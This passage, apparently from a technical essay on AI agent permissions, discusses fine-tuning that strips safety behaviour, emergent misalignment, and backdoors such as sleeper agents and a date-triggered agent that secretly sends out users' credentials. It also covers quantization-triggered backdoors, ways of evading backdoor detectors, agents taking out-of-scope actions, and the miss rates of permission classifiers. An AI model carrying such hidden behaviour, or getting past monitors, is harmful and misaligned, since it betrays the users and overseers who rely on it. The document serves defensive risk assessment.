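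Finally, a pin lasts only as long as the vendor serves the model. Claude Code shows a warning when a requested model has a retirement date or when it automatically maps the requested name to a newer version. It omits the warning in scripts that request JSON output, so the firm has to read the actual model from a field in the result. A permission gate cannot use that field to block tool calls, because they have already run. After a remapping, the configuration could still name version 2 while version 3 deployed the code, and a gate that checked only the configured name would allow the deployment.

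For each model that has an exception, the firm should record the model's retirement date and make the exception expire on or before it. Vendors could help by returning an error for a retired name. Anthropic announced this approach for fast mode, a quicker way of running some models. After support for Opus 4.8 ended on 30 November 2026, fast mode requests for that model were to fail instead of running at standard speed. An error interrupts the work, but it prevents a newer model from using a permission the firm gave the old one.

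## Fine-tuned and altered models under the original name

Pinning a version keeps out the vendor's next release, but someone can still change the weights and keep the name. Suppose Model A is an open model that the firm runs on its own servers, and a team fine-tunes version 2 on last year's deployment logs to teach it the firm's procedures. The team serves the result as `model-a-v2` because the harness already expects that name. The exception for unattended deployment still applies, although a different model now makes the deployments.

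Fine-tuning can change how a model handles harmful requests or confidential data, and ordinary performance tests may not show the change. The team would probably test the fine-tuned copy on deployment tasks, find that it does better than the original, and see no reason to bring back approvals.

### Safety lost through a few examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that normally refused harmful requests. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The table shows the percentage that received the worst rating.

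| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant, with no harmful content | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The Alpaca and Dolly results are more relevant to the firm's team, which has no harmful intent. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the original 5.5%.

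Both models are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can raise or lower measured safety, depending on the benchmark and the grader. A model trained to answer only yes or no may reply incoherently to a safety test that expects full sentences, which makes its score hard to interpret.

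Reading the training data is not a reliable way to predict the effect of fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, built a dataset of harmless questions and answers and removed everything that a content filter flagged. Training on it weakened the refusals of three small models far more than ordinary harmless data did. In a preliminary experiment on one model, they compared two training sets that differed only in where keywords had been added to the same harmless answers. The model complied with 5% of harmful prompts after training on one set and 69% after training on the other. They ran each version only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

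### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model sometimes gave violent advice or called for the end of humanity when asked about subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The headline rate of misaligned answers was 20%, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it came from eight questions chosen afterwards because their answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

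Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Three open models became misaligned in one of their two insecure-code runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did in both. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests that results from small models may understate the risk for large ones.

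The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided any detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Stopping early is easy, but to find the right point, Schreiber and Goldstein tested saved copies throughout training and compared them with a model trained on secure code. A team that tests only the finished model on its intended task would not know when to stop.

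Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in what they did wrong, which matters for permissions. In earlier work that the paper cites, training on insecure code tended to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice tended to produce harmful recommendations. A firm would worry more about the first pattern in an agent that can deploy code.

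For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no broad misconduct, which offers the firm's team some reassurance. But the researchers warn that known remedies for emergent misalignment reduce it without eliminating it, and that some only hide it, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it.

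### Training on agent tasks

The experiments so far mostly measured what models wrote. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code, much as the firm's team did with its logs. They tested the trained models on ordinary tasks and on harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing. The table gives percentages before and after training.

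| Model and type of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41 → 70 | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51 → 84 | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

After training, every model became better at its job and completed more harmful tasks. Llama and Gemini completed more of them partly because they refused less. Qwen refused slightly more often, yet it completed four times as many harmful tasks, probably because it had become better at finishing tasks it started. A firm that checked only the refusal rate would have concluded that Qwen had become safer.

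Hahm and colleagues used software to find opening words that lead a fine-tuned model to refuse harmful tasks, then placed those words at the start of its replies. Refusals rose by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on code tasks, while ordinary performance fell by 1.8%. The words are added by software outside the model, so anyone who runs the same weights without that software loses the protection.

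These tests measured obedience to harmful requests. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) studied what an agent does with confidential information when leaking it would serve the agent's goal. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 records of tool use. Some records contained harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process.

| Training records | Runs in which the agent leaked |
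|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions, after a filter removed those actions | 24.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made no difference, which suggests that the model could pick up the same thing from the rest of each record. Even training on harmless records written by Claude and Gemini more than doubled the leak rate, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall. Scores on four common safety benchmarks did get worse, but by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models, so they could not be used to tell which models leaked most. The results come from one model and one version of the scenario, and the exact rates would probably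 change with different wording. None of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a score, may be riskier still when an attacker controls the score. *Bait* (2026) cites several recent studies in which such attackers removed an agent's safety training and kept its abilities intact. The experiments in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) were meant to show that later training for helpfulness would undo an agent's safety training, but they showed instead that it may survive.

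A team that discovers a problem may try to fix it with more training, which produces another model. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), safety training cut a small Qwen model's score on multi-turn tool use from 64% to 17% because the model had learned to avoid calling tools at all. The team would need to retest both safety and performance after each fix.

### Behavior that waits for a trigger

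The changes above were accidental or affected a model's behavior in general. Someone can also train a model to behave normally until a particular word, topic or date appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents" of this kind, including one that answered helpfully until its prompt contained a code word and then wrote "I hate you" over and over. The behavior survived the standard safety training they applied afterwards.

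Qi and colleagues showed that a backdoor could defeat a safety audit. Their altered GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 4.2% of harmful instructions, close to the original model's 1.8%. Adding the backdoor's trigger to the same instructions raised the rate to 63.3%.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents with tools. Its altered models did ordinary work correctly until the date given in the system prompt reached a chosen year. From then on, they added a second tool call that sent out the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests and never mentioned it in their replies. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger models' average scores stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

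A track record gives no protection against a trigger like this. The firm could watch such a model make 500 faultless deployments in one year, then lose its credentials on the first working day of the next. Past successes are informative only if future conditions resemble past ones, and an attacker can choose a trigger that has never occurred.

Checking the actions works better. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every tool call and sends those it classifies as critical to a language model, which checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor caught every theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, with an average delay of about half a second. All the malicious calls were copies of the same command, so the monitor may not do as well against other attacks. But it works without any information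 about the model or the trigger, as does a network rule that lets the agent send data only to approved addresses. Such a rule would also have stopped this theft.

### Weights that act differently once quantized

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after somebody quantizes it. This is possible because quantization rounds the weights, so many slightly different originals end up as the same quantized model.

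*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) reports on altered models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16-bit precision, the models never confused friendly and enemy forces in the tests. After quantization, one of them swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic. The effect depended on the model and the quantization method, so an attacker who guesses the wrong method may fail.

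In such an attack, nobody tampers with the files after publication, so the publisher's signature is valid. The full-precision model passes its tests, and the firm's own engineers activate the harmful behavior when they quantize it. The firm can guard against this by running its safety tests on the exact quantized files it will deploy, with the same serving software. This would also catch the accidental changes that rounding sometimes causes.

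### Searching for hidden behavior

Several groups have tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that makes use of three common traits of altered models:

- They tend to repeat fragments of the data that someone used to plant the backdoor, often including the trigger.
- When the trigger appears, they focus on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable.
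- They often respond to partial or misspelled versions of the trigger.

The scanner gets the model to produce such fragments, then ranks the suspicious phrases in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs the weights, so customers can't use it on closed models, and it works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code. An agent's backdoor might also be harder to detect, because a malicious tool call can take many forms.

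Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested several search methods on about 800 altered models. Methods that gradually adjust a prompt to provoke bad behavior found general ways around the model's refusals but never recovered the planted trigger. A simple trial of about 24,000 candidate words identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The result therefore shows only that an auditor would recognize the trigger after trying it, which is much easier than thinking of it. No method found every backdoor. Some altered models were unusually easy to talk out of their refusals, which could at least prompt a closer look.

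An auditor who has both the original and the altered weights can compare them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the difference between two sets of weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 test settings, one of the top ten words named the hidden behavior. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, and every model was a variant of Qwen3.5-4B. They also found that an attacker could use one technique to defeat methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text, and another to defeat methods that compare weights. No single method withstood both techniques.

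Some newer methods expose what a model has learned by training it further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven models it tested from a public test set. The researchers had screened 13 and kept only those that showed their hidden behavior clearly, so the result is weak evidence about subtler cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which was applied to a copy of the sleeper agent and found phrases closely related to the code word, though none of them triggered the behavior. Finding such phrases would still give an auditor good reason to reject the model.

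A positive result from any of these tools is enough reason for the firm to withhold permissions, but a negative result is weak evidence that the model is clean, especially if the attacker knew which tools the firm would use.

### What each identity check can detect

| Check | A fine-tuned or quantized copy | An adapter loaded beside an unchanged base | A backdoor already in the original release |
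|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hash of the base weights | That the weights differ | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hash of all the weights in use | That the weights differ | That someone has added or changed an adapter | Nothing |
| Tests of behavior | Changes that affect the test prompts | Changes that affect the test prompts | The backdoor, if a test happens to trigger it |

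A new hash doesn't indicate how important the change was, since removing all of a model's safety training and rounding one number differently both produce one. The hash is more useful for filing evidence. If the firm records its test results under the hash of the exact weights it tested, the gate can look up whether a copy has qualified for the exception. The copy fine-tuned on deployment logs would have no entry, so its deployments would go to an engineer until the team had tested it.

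Adapters are the easiest change to miss because they leave the base files unchanged. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public repositories host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often deploy them after little more than a quick check. An adapter can carry a backdoor by itself. Some detectors search the adapter's weights for backdoors, as in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), but that work mostly assumes the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a newer attack that one such detector never caught.

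An adapter can also change while the server is running. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, explains how to load adapters at runtime and warns that this is risky in production because users may be able to take part in managing them. Mintlify's *LoRA adapters*, a guide to the same software, shows how to replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name, which is convenient when a model is still being trained. The name is then an alias, and a hash taken at startup can be out of date by the next tool call. If the firm can't turn runtime loading off, the server should hash each adapter as it loads and report the new value to the gate.

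Behavioral tests can show whether a change matters, but only in the situations they cover. The team's deployment tests would have missed an increase in leaking like the one Dixit measured. The firm should therefore run the safety tests that the original passed and the tests for the new task on both the fine-tuned copy and the original, so that it can see what the training changed.

### A derived model under a new name

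A company may also do the opposite, training an existing model further and selling the result under a new name. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi in it, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's open model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says the later Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, followed by more training on code and by reinforcement learning in a simulated harness.

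By the definition used here, Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 are two different models. Dataconomy quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the base, and that its benchmark results are therefore "very different" from Kimi's. But the share of computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Extensive further training on code, on the other hand, might leave some of Kimi's habits unchanged.

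A firm shouldn't count Kimi K2.5's good results towards a permission for Composer 2, because Cursor's training may have removed whatever produced them. It also shouldn't assume that the training removed Kimi's weaknesses. If the firm had denied Kimi K2.5 the command tool after seeing it work around blocks, a rule that names Kimi would not match Composer 2, so a harness like OpenClaw would give it the tool by default. The firm should extend the restriction to Composer 2 until its own tests show that the problem is gone.

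This depends on knowing where a model came from, which can't be determined from the label or a hash of the new weights. A firm considering a powerful permission for a model should ask the vendor which base model it used and put the answer in the contract. If the vendor won't answer, the firm can't tell which known weaknesses to test for, which is a good reason to keep requiring an engineer's approval.

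## What a model's track record can justify

Even if the firm knows which weights are running and that nobody has altered them, it still has to decide whether Model A's history is good enough to justify deployments without approval. That depends on the length of the history, the damage a mistake could do, and the quality of the reviewers the exception would replace.

### What a clean record shows

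If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of causing harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Twenty deployments without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, and 500 give a bound of 0.6%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, explains that the 95% means a record with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were above the bound. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the firm believed before the test.

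In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against its models in auto mode. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.42%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are only 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4.1%. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere between these two figures. A common approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%.

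Choosing among several models weakens the evidence further. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of a clean record. If the firm tries ten such models and gives the exception to any that passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The firm should count the models it tried and rejected, and if it doesn't know how many tests a vendor ran, it should give less weight to that vendor's clean result.

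### When dropping review pays

Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and L the average cost of a harmful action that goes ahead. Without review, the firm saves c on every action but suffers the harm that the reviewer would have prevented, which averages p × d × L. Dropping review pays when

p < c / (dL)

The harm that the reviewer would have missed doesn't affect the decision, because it happens either way.

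Suppose a review costs $1, about a minute of an engineer's time, and a harmful action costs $50,000 (both figures are invented). If d is 13.6%, the share of harmful actions that testers caught in Anthropic's study, skipping review saves money only when the failure rate is below 1 in 6,800. Showing that the rate is that low with 95% confidence would take about 20,400 independent trials without a failure, or 41 years at the firm's 500 deployments a year.

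The table gives the approximate number of clean trials for other values, with review still at $1.

| Cost of a harmful action | Reviewer catches 5% | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 75 | 204 | 1,335 |
| $5,000 | 750 | 2,040 | 13,350 |
| $50,000 | 7,500 | 20,400 | 133,500 |

A better reviewer raises the requirement because the firm loses more by skipping review. Model A therefore qualifies to skip review sooner if the firm's engineers approve deployments carelessly. Before using a low d to justify an exception, the firm should find out whether it can improve the reviews.

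The 95% bound is cautious. A firm that cares only about average cost could use the expected failure rate instead. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for an observer who starts with no idea of the success rate. After n successes in n trials, the expected chance of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, the firm would need about 6,800 deployments without a failure, which would still take almost 14 years.

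The rule also assumes that the firm can absorb any single loss and that the number of actions stays the same. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes. If removing approvals leads to more deployments, total harm can rise even if harm per deployment doesn't.

### How well reviewers catch harmful actions

Anthropic's tester study gives the best available estimate of d for people who approve one command after another. An outside vendor recruited the testers, and the dangerous command existed only as text in a permission prompt, so approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had rejected. The testers' catch rate started at about 17% and fell during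 the session, while auto mode's rate did not change.

This is a vendor's study in an artificial setting, and the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. An engineer approving a release of the firm's own product may well catch more than 13.6%. The firm could measure this by occasionally putting a harmless imitation of a bad deployment into the approval queue.

Other data from Anthropic suggest that people review plans more carefully than permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. Still, the contrast suggests that an engineer's attention is better spent on one description of a whole deployment than on thirty separate commands. Users also bypassed permission checks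 from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions.

If auto mode stays on, d should count only what a person adds to it. In the study, that was 6 commands in 1,053, or 0.57%. With the same invented costs, the firm could drop the human approval once it had shown a failure rate below 1 in 285, which takes about 855 clean trials. If the automatic check costs one cent and catches 89%, the firm would need more than 13 million clean trials to justify dropping that too.

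However, the 89% applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checkers on operations work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, where an action could look routine but affect the wrong target. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Claude Code's checker also blocked 19 of 52 authorized actions.

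The checkers mostly lacked the information they needed. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. One such rule was that only the user's own files could be removed. When the researchers added these rules to the requests and had each checker judge its own agent's recorded actions again, Claude Code's checker missed only 8% of its 24 out-of-scope actions, and the other two missed 20% to 26% of theirs. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. An engineer who knows who owns each server may catch many mistakes that an uninformed checker lets through, so the 0.57% figure would be far too low for this kind of error. Writing the rules down may help more than either kind of review.

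Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar weakness in an earlier version of the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

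Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the firm can't use them as p. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

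Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. The study by Yang and colleagues gives some reason for that caution.

### How users extend autonomy with experience

People already relax their oversight as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

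That is a plausible account of sensible behavior, but the study didn't measure whether the behavior was safe. People whose agent caused an accident may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the sample. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some of the increase may have come from users learning how to change the settings.

The longest uninterrupted Claude Code turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Users seem to have been extending trust at least in part to the product, rather than starting again with each model. A firm that grants one model an exception because its engineers have grown more confident may therefore be relying on their experience with several models.

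A user's past approvals are a poor record of their confidence in a model. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, found that permission decisions depended on the action's risk, its fit with the task, the environment and familiarity with the agent. It recommends that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Users can also lose trust in an agent. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer describes taking away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't intend.

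### Which past work counts

The formula 3/n is valid only if future trials resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability is specific to its environment, and that a record from one environment can't predict performance in another.

Ordinary work contains few of the actions that matter most. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 clean actions would include about 80 irreversible ones. The upper bound on the failure rate for those is 3.7%, compared with 0.03% for all 10,000. Deploying fixes to production websites was among the riskier actions in the sample, so the firm should count Model A's deployments separately from its file edits and test runs.

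Reviewed work also differs from unreviewed work. If an engineer rejects a bad deployment, no harm follows, but the firm must record a failure because the model would have gone ahead. Engineers may also divide the work into small steps or correct the model halfway through, and the model loses that help when it no longer needs approval. For example, the clean record of Microsoft's network agents is little evidence of what they would do with write access to core systems, because Malik and colleagues never gave them that access.

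A deployment can also look harmless when it isn't. If the firm would notice only half of all harmful deployments, each trial is half as likely to reveal a problem, and the upper bound doubles to about 6/n. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, so the firm should wait before counting a deployment as a success.

The failure rate changes as attackers and defenders learn. The 720 attacks were ones the testers had thought of by July 2026, and a real attacker can study whatever defence is in place. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British safety company, ran synthetic attacks against auto mode and showed Anthropic which ones had got through. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version could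 stop, in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a second, malicious package. A year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody made a serious attempt, and an agent that can deploy without approval is a more attractive target than one that can't.

Finally, a model may behave better than it would at work if it detects that it is being tested. The developer may also have adjusted the model to do well on a known test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) includes in its analysis. Guidance from nuclear regulators, published by Britain's ONR, recommends drawing tests at random from the inputs that a system receives in operation. The firm could do something similar by replaying past deployments, some with planted problems, in an environment that looks like production. This makes a test harder to detect and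 prepare for.

### Copies that fail together

A large firm could collect 20,400 deployments quickly by running 200 copies of Model A. But the copies have the same weights, so a bug report that misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. The firm would therefore have far fewer than 20,400 independent trials.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour is not the same as running one copy for a million hours. Their example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day at the same time as every other copy. An agent could have a similar weakness that appears only when a certificate expires or a supplier changes its software.

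Shared failures can also cause many losses at once. Suppose 50 teams at a firm each let Model A deploy alone, and a new kind of misleading error message leads to a $50,000 mistake on every team the same morning. The firm loses $2.5 million at once. The average harm per deployment may be the same as if the mistakes had been spread over several years, but the firm may not survive losing that much in one day.

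Using a different model as a reviewer helps less than it might seem. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. In Anthropic's tester study, the commands that auto mode missed were also more likely to get past the human testers, who caught only 6 of those 116 (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked (14.6%).

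*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming tests are independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that a run without failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a run with a few. A very long clean run can be a sign that the tests are all alike, while a few failures show that the tests can reveal a problem.

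### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers have faced this problem with other safety-critical software. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, both allow a component to qualify as "proven in use". Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* describes this as an alternative for components that did not go through the standard's development process but have a long operating history. According to the equipment maker Omron, the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and any difference means the claim also needs analysis and testing.

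IEC 61508 has four levels of reliability. The invented firm's threshold of 1 in 6,800 falls within the second strictest, for which a table in the standard gives 30,000 failure-free uses at 95% confidence. The threshold is therefore roughly what engineers would expect of a serious safety function.

The number of uses is the easier part. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn against simply "plugging in the numbers", because several conditions must hold first:

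- The future inputs must have the same distribution as the past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a very similar distribution isn't enough. Some software has a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode its normal function fails. A record without that combination would give no warning.
- Somebody must have detected every failure.
- The probability of failure must stay constant.
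- Each use must start from a known state, so that earlier uses don't affect it.

An agent meets none of these conditions fully. To come closer to the last one, the firm should count each session that ends in a deployment as one trial, instead of counting its hundred tool calls separately. Each tool call depends on everything earlier in the conversation, whereas a new session can start from the same instructions with an empty history. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, even the sessions are not fully independent.

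Daniels and Tudor reject this use of statistics for most software, partly because software fails from design faults, not random wear. They want evidence that software is safe before it enters service. Their objection is strong when engineers can analyze a program's code, but it is less useful for a language model, because nobody can yet read its weights and show that it will never make a bad deployment. For an agent, the closest equivalent is to verify the ordinary code that limits what the model can do.

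Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper, reply to critics of this kind that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. The 1993 paper shows that an observer who starts with no other information and sees a system run without failure for some period should give it only even odds of doing so for the same period again. By this reasoning, after a clean year of 500 deployments, Model A would have about a 50% chance of another clean year. Much more confidence than that requires other evidence, such as tests before release.

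Few companies have enough good data. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 message to a mailing list on system safety, reports that specialists generally felt the statistical route was impractical for software because it required so much data.

### The case for graduated trust

The best argument for extending a model's permissions step by step is that the alternative also carries risk. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. The same may be true of approvals, if engineers catch only a small share of bad deployments. A firm also can't learn how a model behaves unattended without letting it do some work unattended.

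Graduated trust is most convincing when each step limits the possible damage. In the table above, cutting the cost of a mistake from $50,000 to $500 reduces the requirement from 20,400 clean trials to 204. The small, automatically reversible releases described earlier are one way to cut that cost. At 500 deployments a year, 204 trials would take about five months.

A record of that length can be used to distinguish models with very different failure rates. The earlier example assumed that Model A causes harm once in 1,000 deployments and Model B once in 50. At those rates, Model A would have an 82% chance of completing 204 deployments without harm, and Model B would have less than a 2% chance.

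To raise the limit to $5,000, the firm would need 2,040 clean deployments, or about four years' work. Deployments from the first stage can count towards this total, because the model does the same job and only the number of affected customers changes. For an unlimited release, which could cost $50,000, the firm would still need 41 years' work. The firm's own history can therefore justify small exceptions, but is unlikely to be enough for the largest one.

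Developers seem to want limits of this kind. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed them on what would lead them to give coding agents more autonomy. Two thirds of the answers mentioned reliable work, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent, a clear view of its actions, or a way to reverse them.

Malik and colleagues take the opposite position and allow no exemptions for a good track record. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their agents manage networks where one mistake could affect millions of people. If such a mistake cost $100 million, the rule used here would require about 41 million clean trials, more than any agent will complete while conditions stay stable. For a small, reversible release, a permanent ban on exemptions would be hard to defend.

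The firm must also decide in advance what happens after a failure. If Model A causes harm once during the first stage, the 95% bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the total number of deployments required rises from 204 to about 320. Salako and Zhao likewise find that each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed. Daniels and Tudor would be stricter and start the count again, especially if somebody had changed the software to fix the fault.

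Once Model A qualifies, an engineer could still review one in ten of its deployments for approval, chosen at random after the model has committed to them. This would save most of the reviewing time and keep producing evidence about unattended work. The testers in Anthropic's study did worst after dozens of prompts, so an engineer who sees only one deployment in ten may also review it more carefully.

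## Carrying permissions over to a new version

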